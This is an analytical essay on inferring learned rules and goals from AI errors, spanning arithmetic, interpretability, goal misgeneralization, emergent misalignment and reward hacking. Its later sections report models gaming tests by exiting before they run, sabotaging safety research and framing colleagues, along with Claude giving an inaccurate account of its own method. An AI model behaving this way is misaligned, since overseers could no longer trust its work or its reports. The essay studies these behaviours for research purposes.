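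If a network has learned to read ten equally common digits, its fallback gives each digit a probability of 10 per cent. Falling back on an unfamiliar input therefore produces a low-confidence guess, so a confident error is some evidence that the network is doing more than that. But if 95 per cent of the scans used to train a medical network were healthy, it might call every scan from an unfamiliar machine healthy with about 95 per cent confidence. These errors would be confident and consistent, but would show only how common healthy scans were in training.

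Language models can also acquire a fallback during fine-tuning, a later stage of training on examples of desired answers. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) compared models whose training differed only in the answers attached to unfamiliar examples. The models' later answers to unfamiliar questions followed the pattern of those examples. Changing the training answers is a strong test, but it requires control over the training.

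Kalai and colleagues argue that tests encourage models to guess. Under ordinary marking, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right would therefore average 0.1 points by guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60 per cent sure would then average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline.

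Asking the same question under both marking schemes may also expose guesses. If the model answers under the first and declines under the second, its original answer was probably a guess. If it answers both times, the result is less clear, because DeepSeek-V3 gave birthdays even when told to answer only if it knew.

Some guesses have no rule behind them. A person's name doesn't determine their birthday, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't memorized. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model trained to match its training text will make such errors even if the text contains no mistakes. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong before any later training. They also cite OpenAI's finding that, before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities matched how often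 it was right, but matched less well afterwards. A model's confidence may therefore mean different things at different stages of its training.

Confidence is poor evidence of a rule unless we know how confident the model would have been without the relevant part of the input. In the invented example, the model gives "moment" a probability of 98 per cent, but without the coded word it would have given 99.9 per cent. The coded word moved the model towards the right answer, although not far enough, so this confident error is compatible with partly successful decoding. A researcher could check this by blanking out the coded word and measuring the probability again.

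### When the test is at fault

Sometimes a model's correct answer is marked wrong because the answer key is mistaken. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 questions out of 1,000. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time makes about 200 real errors, so the key causes less than a tenth of the answers marked wrong. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time makes about ten real errors, so the key causes about two thirds. These false errors would look highly systematic, because a good model would give the same "wrong" answer every time and other good models would agree with it. This might account for some of the tendency of more accurate models to make more similar errors. Hägele and colleagues assume for simplicity that no labels are wrong. Experts could check for such mistakes by reviewing the questions on which several strong models agree with each other but not with the key.

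An item can also have more than one reasonable answer. Firestone (2020) notes in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that one person might call Michelangelo's *David* a man and another might call it marble, even though they see in much the same way. Many networks label a certain picture of a teapot "golf ball", but people might give "golf ball" as their second choice. Asking people to rank several answers would show whether they do.

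A repeated error can also come from the limited answers a model is allowed to give. Researchers have made patterns of noise that networks confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "black and white bars". When Zhou and Firestone gave people some of the same labels to choose from, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. For these images, the error shows which label fits best, but doesn't show that the network mistakes noise for a real crossword.

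Firestone argues that a fair comparison has to allow for limits on performance, as distinct from competence. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float, so poor control of their hands may explain the dropping. In another example, people can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy falls sharply if the patch gets slightly smaller. Researchers selected such patches by testing people, then found that networks' accuracy on them declined gradually. They took this as a sign of a fundamentally different process, but when Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy fell sharply too.

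Researchers can also give a network limits like those of human vision. Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures of cats until networks fitted with a simulated human retina classified them as dogs. The alterations gave the cats doglike features, and people who saw the pictures only briefly also called them dogs.

Language models raise the same problem. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute about nested clauses, in which a verb must agree with a noun several words back. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than language models. Lampinen replied that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.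 The examples may have taught the models the task instead of revealing what they already knew, but the same could be true of the people's practice, so the original comparison doesn't show that only people had the ability.

In another case, models did well at letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. If a model's errors disappear when it has such a tool, they probably came from the counting.

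Some errors depend on how much computation a model does before answering. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that can repeat its internal processing more or fewer times. The model had to complete a sentence by naming what was too big when someone who puts glow sticks in jars needs larger jars. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. A researcher who saw only the early answer might have inferred that the model had learned a rule to repeat a recent noun.

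Some failures remain in a fairer test. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. The networks performed at chance or only slightly above it, although they easily learned to judge whether one shape was inside another. Firestone argues that this difference from people is real, because people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and people's own limits can't explain why people did better.

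*Language Models as Models of Language* asks why researchers excuse occasional errors in people but not in models. If an adult who says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim", a model that makes an occasional error may know the correct form too. The paper also considers the possibility that people's knowledge is closer to what they do than linguists usually assume. In that case, people's errors should be treated as evidence of gaps in their knowledge, as models' errors are.

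### Is a fallback a rule?

Those who treat errors as evidence of what a model has learned can accept most of these explanations. GPT-4's tendency to replace an unlikely word with a likely one is also a fact about the model. It meets the demanding standard that Brown and VanLehn set for subtraction bugs, since McCoy and colleagues predicted the particular wrong word. In the sense used here, "give the likelier sentence when the decoding is uncertain" describes part of the learned rule. But someone might first infer that the model had learned a faulty cipher rule, and correcting its idea of the cipher would be the wrong remedy.

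This reply is weaker for noise. Once r and q are known, we can predict how often a model will fail at an untested length, but not what it will answer. If we called that a rule, any regularity in the errors would count as one, and saying that errors reveal rules would mean very little. It seems better to keep the word "rule" for cases where we can predict the wrong answers to new items, and to describe the noise as a limit on how reliably the model carries out whatever rule it has.

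The reply fails when the answer key is wrong. The model's answer may still be evidence of a rule, but that rule could be the one the model was meant to learn.

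## Do rules inferred from errors match what is found inside the network?

A model can get long sums wrong because of a faulty rule, noise or a tendency to give likely answers, and its answers alone may not show which. Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes before giving an answer. Arithmetic is again a good test case for comparing the two kinds of evidence.

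### Reading and changing internal activity

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's activity. For example, they might run a network on thousands of sums, record the activity in one layer, and train the probe to predict the tens digit of each answer. If the probe also works on new sums, the activity contains information about that digit, though the network may not use it.

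Researchers have to change something inside a network to find out whether the network uses it. In ablation, they switch off one part, usually by setting its activity to zero or to its average value, and see which answers get worse. In patching, they copy a part's activity from one input to another. Suppose a network answers 226 − 68 with 158 and 21 + 17 with 38. If copying a part's activity from the second problem into the first makes 38 more likely and 158 less likely, that part matters to the answer. Both methods can mislead, because the change may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, or another part may make up for the change.

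### Answers that are wrong by a digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) began by observing that language models asked for 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. The correct answer is 833. If a model represented each number as a single, slightly imprecise quantity, its wrong answers should cluster around 833. Answers that are further away but have only one wrong digit suggest that it handles the digits separately.

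Researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Meta's eight-billion-weight model, on 5,000 sums of seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. That figure is weaker evidence, since an answer that is off by one usually has only one wrong digit too, but the wrong digit was often not the last one. The researchers also asked the model which of two numbers was larger when the numbers differed in a single digit. A model that compared quantities should make fewer errors on 121 and 821 than on 121 and 124, but Llama was wrong on 8 per cent of the pairs with different hundreds digits and 6 per cent of those with different units digits.

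Levy and Geva then looked for separate digits inside the model. Their probes placed each digit on a circle, with neighbouring digits 36 degrees apart. The probes recovered every digit of a number 91 per cent of the time in Llama and 92 per cent of the time in Mistral 7B. A probe that placed whole numbers on one circle was right less than 1 per cent of the time, but it needed far more precision, because 2,000 numbers on a circle are only 0.18 degrees apart. Other number bases are a better control, because reading digits in base 9 or 11 takes about as much precision as reading them in base 10. Probes for bases other than 10 typically recovered no more than 20 per cent of numbers, though base 5 did somewhat better.

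To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle while the model was completing a prompt such as "375 + 0 =". This should shift the digit by 5, so moving the 7 should change it to a 2 and give 325. Across all the numbers they tried, the model gave exactly the intended answer 10 to 15 per cent of the time, depending on the digit, and a close answer about half the time. A random number would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. So the circles affect the answer, but the model probably also stores the number in some other way. Levy and Geva also multiplied the altered activity by 19, so the experiment is better evidence that the circles can change an answer than that the model normally depends on them.

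### Chains of carries

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a much smaller network that they had trained only to add five-digit numbers. Like a language model, it writes its answer from left to right, so it has to allow for carries from columns it hasn't written yet.

Quirke and Barez found that the network handles a typical digit with three attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. One head adds the two digits in the column. Another checks whether the next column to the right adds up to 10 or more, or to exactly 9. The last checks whether the column after that adds up to 10 or more. The network adds 1 to the digit if the next column makes at least 10, or if it makes exactly 9 and the column after it makes at least 10. When Quirke and Barez ablated the head that adds the two digits, the loss on sums without carries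 rose from 0.05 to 3.7, which is roughly equivalent to the probability of the right digit falling from 95 to 2.5 per cent. They did not test their account of how the network combines the three results.

This method gets 45 + 55 right. The hundreds column has nothing to add, but the tens make 9 and the units make 10, so the network writes 1 in the hundreds place. The method should fail on 445 + 555. The hundreds and tens each make 9, and since neither makes 10, the network writes 0 in the thousands place. The other three digits correctly come out as 0, so the method predicts an exact wrong answer, 0 instead of 1000, as a subtraction bug does. Quirke and Barez report that the network does well on sums like 45 + 55 and badly on sums like 445 + 555.

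It is less clear that the mechanism predicted the errors. The paper's introduction describes the failure as a prediction that experiments then confirmed, but the researchers based it on an analysis of the steps that any method of adding must include. That analysis led them to plot the network's errors separately for sums with chains of carries, where they saw the failure. They worked out what the attention heads do afterwards, to explain an error they already knew about. A second network, trained from a different random start, had the same weakness, which is better evidence because they hadn't built their account around that network.

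Without the analysis, the researchers might easily have missed the errors. A carry from the units column affects the thousands digit only when the units digits add up to at least 10, which has a probability of 0.45, and the tens and hundreds digits each add up to 9, which has a probability of 0.1 for each column. This happens in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45 of random sums, or about one in 220, so a test of 100 random sums has a 64 per cent chance of containing no such case.

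### Looking one digit ahead

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) began with internal evidence. The researchers trained probes to read the digits of a three-digit sum from inside Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 7B just before each model wrote the first digit. The probes predicted the first digit well, the tens digit less well, and the units digit correctly less than 24 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore proposed that the models look only one digit ahead.

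To write the first digit of the answer to 147 + 255 = 402, a model has to determine whether to add a carry to 1 + 2. The tens digits add up to 9, so there is a carry only if the units produce one. A model that uses only the hundreds and tens digits has to pick 3 or 4 at random, so half the time it will wrongly begin with 3. On 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so there is a carry whatever the units are, and the same model should get the first digit right.

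The researchers tested this with five sets of 100 sums. The table gives the share of first digits that each model got right.

| Tens digits | Example | Prediction | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9, no carry from the units | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Below 9, carry from the units | 236 + 125 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 10 or more | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Exactly 9, no carry from the units | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 86% |
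| Exactly 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 81% |

The models failed where the rule predicts they would and almost nowhere else. All the sums have the same length, so noise that grows with length can't explain why the models failed on some and not others.

But the last two rows also show that the rule is too simple. If a model ignored the units, any tendency to add a carry would raise its score on one set and lower it on the other by about as much, so the two scores would add up to about 100 per cent. Mistral's add up to 148 and Gemma's to 167, so both models must have some information about the units when they write the first digit.

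The probes may have missed this because they tested for the wrong thing. To write the first digit of 147 + 255, a model has to compute whether 7 + 5 is at least 10, but not that the answer ends in 2. A probe for the carry might therefore have done better than a probe for the digit. Here the errors help correct the internal evidence that suggested the rule.

Baeumel and colleagues also compare the rule with overall accuracy, which is a weaker test. They predict that the models will get 97.4 per cent of first digits right, which is close to Gemma's 97.1 and not far from Mistral's 94.6. But they treat the 19 possible sums of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally common. The most common sum is 9, which comes from ten of the 100 pairs, so the rule predicts about 95 per cent. Accuracy also fell roughly as the rule predicts when the models had to add more numbers at once, but noise would cause a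 decline too.

Mistral and Gemma make their errors when the tens add up to 9 and the answer depends on the units. Quirke and Barez's network gets similar sums right and fails only when two columns in a row add up to 9. A tester can therefore use the shortest chain of carries that causes errors to estimate how far ahead a network looks, without examining its internals.

### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism behind correct answers. They used patching to find the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter most in simple arithmetic, and then the most important neurons within them. A neuron is a single unit whose activity can be high or low. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic performance.

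Many of these neurons follow a simple pattern. One activates on subtraction problems whose answer is between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range more likely. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. On 226 − 68, many such neurons each make 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the model's answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the model has neither a general algorithm for arithmetic nor a memorized table of answers.

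The researchers grouped the neurons by pattern and ablated one group at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the group's pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and by less on other problems. This is good evidence that the neurons help to produce correct answers. However, the researchers chose the patterns by eye and acknowledge that people may see the patterns they expect.

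The mechanism explains the errors much less well. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama got right with 50 that it got wrong. They thought the model might fail when too few of its small rules applied to a problem, but on average more of them applied to the problems it got wrong. The neurons did give slightly less total support to the correct answer on those problems, which may explain why the model failed but not why it gave a particular wrong answer. A more revealing test would add up the neurons' support for every possible answer and check whether the model's actual wrong answer gets the most.

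Small rules could also produce the errors that Levy and Geva found in the same model. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180, and another raises the scores of answers that end in 8. Together they favour 158, 168 and 178. If the other neurons don't single out the correct one, any wrong answer among them will be off by exactly 10 or 20. Such errors are good evidence that the model doesn't add numbers as if they were lengths on a ruler, but they don't show whether it adds the digits column by column or combines many small rules.

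### A model's own account of its method

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel processes. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out the last digit from the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, where you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

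The researchers found the mechanism by studying a correct answer rather than errors, but it still implies what some errors should look like. If the estimate is too low by about ten, the nearest number ending in 5 is 85, and if it is too high by about ten, the nearest is 105. A pupil who uses the school method and forgets to carry also gets 85, so that answer wouldn't distinguish the two methods. An answer of 105 would favour the estimate, since forgetting to carry can't make a sum too large.

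Asking a model how it added two numbers is therefore a poor substitute for examining its errors or internal activity, at least for Claude. Claude's training data includes many descriptions of how people add, and it can repeat one without having used that method. A correct answer doesn't reveal the mismatch between the method Claude describes and the one it uses, because both give 95.

### Different mechanisms without any errors

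Errors can't show which rule a network has learned if the network makes none. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing by 59, so that 30 + 40 gives 11. The networks they compared solved all 3,481 (59 × 59) possible problems correctly, so no problem could make them give different answers.

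Zhong and colleagues nevertheless found two mechanisms, both of which place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The "Clock" method adds the angles of the two numbers, as we do when we work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. The "Pizza" method takes the point halfway between the two numbers and checks which line through the centre it lies on. The midpoints of 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all lie on the line that passes midway between 12 and 1, and each of these pairs adds up to 1 o'clock.

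The Pizza method has a weak spot. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. This affects the scores that the network gives to each possible answer c before it chooses the highest:

Clock: score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle between consecutive numbers. Both scores are highest when c is the correct answer. If w is 360/59 degrees, the Clock method always gives the correct answer a score of 1. The Pizza method also gives it a score of 1 when a and b are equal, but only about 0.03 for 30 + 1, because the points for 30 and 1 are almost opposite each other on the circle. In one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle,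 and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

The researchers also measured how the score for an answer responds to small changes in the representation of each number. The Pizza method starts by averaging the two numbers, so the score should respond the same way to changes in either. On a measure where 100 per cent means identical responses, this network reached 99 per cent and another network, which seemed to use the Clock method, reached 33 per cent.

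The researchers could also tell the two networks apart by their errors, but only after removing parts of them. Each network uses several circles with different values of w, which compensate for each other's weaknesses. When the researchers removed all but one circle from the Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, and it got every problem wrong for certain differences between a and b. When they did the same to the Clock network, its accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles each, the Pizza network got 91 per cent right and the Clock network 100 per cent.

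This is a strong case against relying on errors to find out how a network works. It doesn't count against using them to find the learned rule, since both networks had learned the same one, addition with remainders. Someone who only wants correct sums from the intact networks needs to know only the rule, but someone who plans to shrink a network to save computing power also needs to know how it works.

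Later work disputes how different the two mechanisms are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that the Clock network's activity forms the same filled disc as the Pizza network's, and that its scores also depend on the difference between the two numbers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both networks carry out one abstract algorithm. Each group of neurons favours answers at regular intervals (about four apart in one Pizza group), and together the groups narrow these down to a single answer. The two networks may well differ in detail but agree at this more abstract level. So even with full access to a network, researchers have to decide which differences matter before they can say whether two mechanisms are the same.

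### From an error to its cause

Researchers can also combine errors with internal methods. In 2024 the research organisation Transluce investigated why Llama 3.1 8B chose 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. Its tool shows which neurons are most active while the model answers and briefly describes what each responds to. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had trained another language model to write these descriptions for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and found them about as good as a human expert's by automated measures.

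Some of the active neurons were associated with dates, such as that of the 11 September attacks, and others with Bible verses. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, just as 11 September comes after 8 September. When the researchers suppressed these neurons, the model answered correctly.

The error alone could not have led the researchers to the Bible. It suggests that the model compares 11 with 8 as whole numbers, but that rule fits dates, verses and software versions equally well. Further questions might narrow it down. For example, no month has 45 days, so a model that treats the numbers only as dates might do better on 9.8 and 9.45, while one that treats them as verses or software versions would probably still go wrong. This approach would take many questions, whereas the tool offered candidates at once.

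The intervention is good evidence that the neurons contributed to the error, but when a question has only two possible answers, anything that disturbs the model enough may change a wrong answer to the right one. A proper control would suppress equally active neurons that have nothing to do with dates or verses, and include questions that the model already gets right, such as whether 9.8 is bigger than 9.3. If the model had confused decimals with verses, suppressing the verse neurons should correct the wrong answers without changing the right ones.

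### Giving up on complete explanations

All of these explanations are partial, and most concern small models or simple tasks. Quirke and Barez came close to fully explaining a network that had one layer and could only add. They gave it three attention heads because that version was the easiest to interpret, although versions with two or four also worked. Nikankin and colleagues identified the neurons behind Llama's correct answers to problems with two numbers, but couldn't explain most of its errors.

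Large laboratories have since lowered their ambitions for interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on practical safety problems. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into parts that people can interpret, but it now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

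One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Another is the growing number of incidents in which a model has done something unwanted and someone has to find out why. Investigators start from the failure and look inside the model for its cause, as Transluce did with 9.11. They need a good explanation of one error rather than a map of the whole network.

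Some of the team's newer tools translate internal activity into ordinary language. Anthropic already uses them in monitoring, though Lindsey cautions that they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A fluent description can be wrong, as Claude's was when it described how it adds numbers. One way to test a description is to use it to predict which questions the model will get wrong and what answers it will give, then ask the model those questions.

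## Does an agent's misbehaviour show which goal it has learned?

An agent is a program that takes a series of actions, such as moving through a video game or running commands on a computer. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to take the actions that led to high rewards. An agent's goal here means the outcome its actions tend to bring about, even when it has to take a different route to get there.

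Inferring a goal is harder than inferring a subtraction bug. A bug predicts a specific answer to each problem, but a goal predicts actions only if we also assume something about how well the agent pursues it. A chess player who loses in ten moves may be trying to win but playing badly, or may be losing on purpose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that behaviour can't reveal an agent's goals without an assumption about how the agent plans, and that watching the agent do many different tasks may not help.

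Even if we assume that the agent plans perfectly, its behaviour may not show which goal it has learned. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that infinitely many reward functions can fit what an agent does in a fixed environment. One of them gives every action the same reward, which makes any behaviour optimal. The paper shows that some of this ambiguity can be avoided by observing the agent in more than one environment, because two goals that lead to the same actions in one may lead to different actions in another.

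### Lost, or heading somewhere else?

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways for an agent to fail in a new situation. It may lose its ability to act competently and get stuck or act at random, or it may act as skilfully as before but pursue the wrong goal. They call the second failure goal misgeneralization.

Langosco and colleagues tried to calculate whether an agent in a small grid had a goal. For each path, they compared its probability if the agent was heading for one of the squares with its probability if the agent had no goal. One path went straight to where the goal had been in training, although the goal had moved. This path was about e^(30 − 14.1), or 8 million, times as probable for an agent with a goal. On another path, the agent got stuck after the starting point moved, and the ratio was e^(69 − 72),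 or about 0.05. The method works in a small grid because each square is a possible goal and there are few squares. They admit that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so researchers have to guess which goals to compare.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Only the coin earned a reward. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

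The agent's score alone could have hidden this, because an agent that goes right will often run into the coin by accident and seem partly successful. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a similar agent got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

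Running past the coin is therefore much more informative than collecting it. Suppose an agent seeking the coin would get it in 95 per cent of levels and run past it to the end in 1 per cent, while an agent that only goes right would get it in 59 per cent and run past it in 35 per cent. (In the remaining levels, the agent dies or gets stuck.) Collecting the coin then favours the hypothesis that the agent seeks it by only 1.6 to 1 (95/59), while running past it favours the hypothesis that the agent only goes right by 35 to 1.

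When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. So the agent could learn to seek the coin, but the original levels rewarded going right just as much.

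### Going right or reaching the wall?

An agent that runs past the coin may have learned to go right, or to reach the wall at the end, where the coin used to be. Both goals fit everything the agent did in the ordinary test. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between the goals by making the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back to it, but this one went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

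However, the agent had two parts that had learned different things. One part chose the actions, while the other, called the critic, estimated how much reward was coming and guided the first part's training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and hardly changed when a coin was visible. A researcher who examined only the critic might have concluded that the agent's goal was the wall.

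"Go right" may also not be a goal at all. The agent always started at the left, so it may have learned only a habit of moving right. Starting it at the right-hand end, with the coin behind it, would show whether it ever turns round. Mazes are a better test, because an agent often has to move away from a place before it can reach it.

### Cheese and corners

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner even if the cheese was elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a related agent trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5 × 5 squares nearest the corner. In about 5,000 new mazes, selected so that the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese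 71.4 per cent of the time.

The agent's choice between the cheese and the corner depended partly on distance. Mini and colleagues could predict the choice 82.4 per cent of the time using three measurements, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. They conclude that the agent has several goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

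The choices alone don't establish this, since an agent with a single goal that gave some weight to the cheese and some to the corner would also be sensitive to distance. Evidence from inside the network is more helpful. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 sets of activity at one point in the network tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced this activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They could often send the agent to a place with no cheese by altering one of 32,768 numbers.

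They could also weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen the pull of the corner, separately or together. This suggests that partly separate processes are involved, whether or not we call them separate goals. But the account is incomplete, because moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any of the edits.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more systematic way to test for goals. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. To see whether the choices were consistent, they gave every object a score for each agent:

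P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73 per cent of the time and A over C 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, although training had never rewarded consistent choices between objects. Agents trained first on one object and then on another also kept some preference for the first object's features. An agent that seems to make a mistake in its current task may therefore be pursuing something that earned a reward in an earlier task.

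### Useless keys

Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key and earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key worked well. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it had already collected.

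*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar weakness in an agent built on a language model. The agent reliably used a key to open a door when it needed one, but objects that looked useful but did nothing also influenced its route. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, two agents can make the same pointless detour for different reasons, one because it was rewarded for opening chests and the other because of the text it was trained on.

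### Bad code or a bad character?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions selected because they gave interesting results, but 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

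Flawed code fits at least two learned rules. The model might have learned to write insecure code or to answer as a malicious person would. Both rules give the same answers to coding requests, so only questions on other topics can distinguish them. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on nearly identical code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security course. Most of the misbehaviour on other topics disappeared. The difference must therefore have come from what the requests implied about the person writing the code.

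In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice on health, law and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance told them to rob a bank. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they associate with a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original model produced bad answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them.

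### The same cheating, different consequences

Reward hacking means getting a reward without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes tests can make the program exit before the tests run. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to do this through reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) says the models also started to reason about harmful goals and to sabotage safety research. But when the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, the models kept hacking and the other misbehaviour did not develop.

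Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. Models that learned to hack without the reassuring prompt became more misaligned on evaluations that, for example, gave them a chance to frame a colleague. Models trained with the prompt hacked too, but scored about the same on these evaluations as models that had never learned to hack. Someone who saw only the hacked solutions couldn't tell which kind of model had written them.

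Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from the prompt, so its effect may depend on the model or the training. Before their model learned to hack, Jose and Stastny also tried to change its view of hacking by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke well of hacking and defended this view in debates. Yet after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents. This suggests that a model's stated opinion of an error is a poor predictor of what else the model will learn from making that error.

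### How far does bad training spread?

Emergent misalignment is less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both very large. It usually appeared late in training, when the models had learned, on average, 93 per cent of the coding task. So a model can learn nearly all of the insecure-coding task without yet misbehaving elsewhere. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that apparently minor features of the training data, such as answer length, could strongly affect the results.

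In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the spread is predictable and that the idea of an evil persona is misleading. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuned model gave less harmful answers to less similar questions, with an average correlation of −0.73. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so the link for single questions is probably weaker. They found no such trend when they instead prompted a model to adopt an evil persona.

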